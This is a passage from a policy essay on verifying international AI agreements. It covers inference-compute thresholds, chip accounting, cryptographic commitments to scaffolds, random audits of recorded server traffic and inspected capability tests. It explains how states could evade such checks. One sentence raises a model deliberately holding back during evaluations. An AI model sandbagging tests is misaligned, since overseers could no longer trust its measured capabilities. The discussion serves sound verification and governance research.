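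Adding inference compute to the training total would not solve the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its weights for each token. At about two operations per weight, an attempt of 100 million tokens takes roughly $10^{19}$ operations, even if the chips reuse no earlier calculations. That is a millionth of the EU threshold, so a single attempt would be too small to notice in the total, however dangerous the task.

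Ord considers two other fixes. One is a second, lower threshold for models trained to use large amounts of inference compute, though this would make the rules less clear. The other is to set thresholds by capability, using tests with large inference budgets. In *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster, Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call, and that evaluators test for dangerous capabilities up to that budget. Signed technical specifications and logs would support the declaration.

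These tests would be better than tests at one small budget. But a limit on each call restricts an agent very little, because it can make hundreds of calls. Caparelli Piochi recognises that agents make the problem worse, and says that declared budgets suit providers who control the servers. A verifying state would need declared limits on the whole attempt and on the number of attempts, and a way to check both.

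### Accounting for what the chips did

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out what checking such declarations would involve. The tested state would declare its large groups of AI chips and what it used them for. The verifying state would then have four jobs:

1. Check that the declared work took place as described, for example that a certain model produced certain outputs.
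2. Check that the declared models, data and code follow the rules, which may include testing the model's capabilities.
3. Check that the declared chips did no other large-scale work.
4. Check that there are no large groups of undeclared chips.

If all four checks succeed, the state can't have broken the rules on a large scale. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so the chance of catching the state is roughly the chance that the weakest check succeeds.

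Baker and colleagues describe six mostly independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. A capable state could probably get around the first three until researchers have done much more work on them.

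The third job comes closest to measuring an inference budget. The verifying state adds up the chip-hours accounted for by the declared work and compares the total with the chip-hours available. A small unexplained remainder is harmless for a limit on training, because nobody can train a leading model on it, but it matters much more for a limit on inference. Ten thousand chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the verifying state accounts for 99 percent of them, the remaining 2,400 are enough for about 7,200 attempts of 100 million tokens each with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

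Baker and colleagues accept this limitation. They define large-scale use as thousands of advanced chips working for several months, and leave smaller uses out of scope, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computing. They warn that small-scale use of a leading model could go undetected because it falls within the sensors' margin of error. Chip security features and copies of network traffic might reveal it, but both need more development.

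The framework also covers scaffolds only indirectly. Baker and colleagues use "code" mainly to mean the algorithms that train a model. Their "data" includes the prompts a model receives and its outputs, so a scaffold would leave traces in the declared data. But it is unclear whether the tested state would have to declare the scaffold itself.

They also leave open whether technical rules achieve the policy aims behind them. A state might prove that its model scored below an agreed level on an agreed test. If the test used a poor scaffold, the state could follow the rule while its full system exceeded that level. Better monitoring of chips would not solve this problem. Baker and colleagues suggest cautious thresholds where precise rules are impossible, with regular reviews.

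They also don't expect any fixed limit to last. As chips and algorithms improve, more states will be able to reach a given capability with less hardware. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

### Committing to a scaffold

Chips suit verification because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and inspectors can count them. Kimi K3, for example, needed 16 GB300 chips in vLLM's test. Inspectors have no comparable way to count scaffolds. A scaffold can be 100 lines of Python, which an engineer can copy in a second and rewrite in an afternoon, and an automatic search can produce new versions continuously.

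Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a rule that covers scaffolds explicitly. States would make cryptographic commitments to every saved version of a model, and to its scaffolds and anything else they use to elicit its abilities or run it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a commitment as a short fingerprint that locks a large piece of data. For a scaffold, the process could work like this:

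1. The tested state packs the scaffold's prompts, tool definitions and code into one archive and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the archive through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma gives a completely different fingerprint.
3. It sends the fingerprint to the verifying state and keeps the archive. The verifying state can't work out the files from the fingerprint. The random number also prevents it from guessing likely files and hashing them to look for a match.
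4. Months later, the verifying state asks to check the scaffold. The tested state puts the archive into a closed computer system that both sides monitor, and the system computes the fingerprint again.

If the fingerprints match, the archive is the one the state had when it made the commitment, because finding a different archive with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The state can also arrange the files in a Merkle tree, which combines their fingerprints into one, and then reveal a single file without the others.

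A commitment proves that a particular scaffold existed on a certain date, but not that the state uses it or has no better one. A dishonest state could commit to a mediocre scaffold and do its important work with another, so the verifying state needs evidence that connects the fingerprint with the work the chips did.

Cankaya also suggests a list of approved AI systems. A state could run a system, whether internal or public, only once it was on the list, perhaps after passing an agreed set of tests. If the tests ran in a closed environment with the owner's own scaffold, the verifying state would not have to guess at a good substitute for that scaffold. It could also test a model trained for one particular scaffold without learning how that scaffold works.

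This would be a large improvement on testing the model alone, but keeping the list current could be difficult. A model's score can change between releases of the same scaffold, as GPT-5.1's did in Codex, so approval of one version is weak evidence about the next. Making a new commitment takes almost no effort, but a thorough capability test can take thousands of runs, so the states would probably have to let small changes through without a full test. They would then have to agree on what counts as small.

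### Random audits of recorded work

To find out which system the chips ran, Cankaya proposes recording all the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers. A simple device on the network cable computes fingerprints of the traffic and sends only those to the verifying state, while the tested state keeps the full record.

The verifying state later picks some fingerprints at random. The tested state must put the matching records into an evaluation system inside its own data centre. Separate computers, each trusted by a different party, rebuild the requests and rerun the model to see whether it gives the recorded output. They also check whether the model is on the approved list and the use is allowed. They compare their results before any answer leaves the system, so neither side has to trust the other's hardware.

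If the state can't produce a matching record, it fails the audit. If the rerun gives a different output, the state may have lied about the model, or there may have been a technical fault. Cankaya wants the states to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, because treating every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement.

The audit doesn't include a check of the scaffold, but the records should make one possible. Any scaffold's prompts and tool lists have to pass through the monitored cable to reach the model, so the evaluation system could compare them with the committed scaffold. A scaffold is easy to hide on a disk but harder to hide while it is running on monitored chips.

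How well random audits work depends on what the verifying state wants to catch. The chance of finding at least one violation follows the repeated-attempt formula, with $p$ as the share of requests that break the rules and $k$ as the number examined. Cankaya applies this to 200,000 chips that handle 17 billion requests a day. If 11,000 checks find no violations, the verifying state can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. That could still be almost 5 million requests a day. At the median request length in AgentX, an attempt of 100 million tokens takes about 700 requests, so the undetected requests could amount to about 6,800 such attempts a day.

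The table gives the chance of catching a state that runs an unapproved system, assuming the audit recognises every violation it examines.

| Share of requests examined | One attempt of 700 requests | 100 such attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1.6 million | 0.04% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | Near certainty |
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | Near certainty |

The first row corresponds to the 11,000 checks, which use zero-knowledge proofs. These prove mathematically that a computation was done correctly and reveal nothing else about it. They would remove the need for a shared evaluation system, but they are slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists a proving time of just under 15 minutes for one pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. At the same rate per token, proving one typical agent request would take about 15 hours. Cankaya treats the proofs as a fallback until they get faster.

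Rerunning the requests is much cheaper. Rerunning 1 percent of them would almost always catch a single long attempt, and might take only about 1 percent as many chips as the state monitors, if reruns are as efficient as the original work. That is close to what Cankaya considers politically acceptable, which is less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 percent. Cankaya also notes that a state cheating in secret has to escape detection every time, so even a moderate chance of discovery could deter it.

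The audits cover only monitored chips and reveal little about private tools. A tool's output passes through the cable as text, so the evaluation system could examine samples of it. But a state would be very reluctant to let classified records into any system that a rival had helped build, even one that released only a verdict. It would probably demand an exemption for military work, and the exemption would cover many of the tools that matter most.

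Cankaya describes the paper as a draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes. Several parts still need engineering work, including the network device and defences against hidden communication that bypasses it. The rule on scaffolds is only two sentences long and lacks details on how to apply it.

### Watching the tests

A lower-tech option is for the verifying state to send people. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give three conditions for a trustworthy test of another state's model. The evaluators must have the right model, the test must not leak either side's secrets, and it must measure the capability in question.

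For the first condition, they propose computing a fingerprint of the weights and the code that runs them during the test, and comparing it with one taken during real use. Secure hardware could do this without revealing the weights or the code. Where that hardware isn't good enough, international inspectors could watch the developer's own researchers carry out the tests. The inspectors would need enough access to be sure they were seeing the right model, but more access makes it easier to steal secrets.

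Inspectors could see some things that a copy of the weights doesn't show, such as which scaffold the researchers use, how many tokens they allow and how they respond when a run fails. But the test would depend on the developer's staff trying to get a high score in front of a rival's inspectors, and the staff may have strong reasons not to try. An inspector can confirm that a test used a particular scaffold, but can't rule out that the researchers have a better one elsewhere.

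Scher and Thiergart therefore list "proof of sufficient capability elicitation" as a separate requirement. Such a proof would show that the test results are reliable even if the developer or the model tried to hold back. They offer no method for producing one and say it may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. They consider protecting secrets and identifying the model fairly narrow technical problems, but see making tests effective as a long-term scientific problem. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their paper says that capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

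Records of real work could provide part of the missing evidence. If the audits showed that a state regularly ran attempts of a billion tokens, a test that stopped at 10 million would be inadequate. If agents in the records completed tasks that the same model had failed in front of inspectors, the verifying state would know that the test had missed something. This comparison can expose poor elicitation, but it can't prove that elicitation was good, since the state may never have tried the dangerous task on monitored chips.

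Scher and Thiergart also suggest using ordinary intelligence work to look for signs of AI systems far more capable than the ones tested. A state that used such systems widely in its economy or armed forces would probably reveal them through their effects. Scher and Thiergart think AI research and cyber operations would be the hardest uses to notice.
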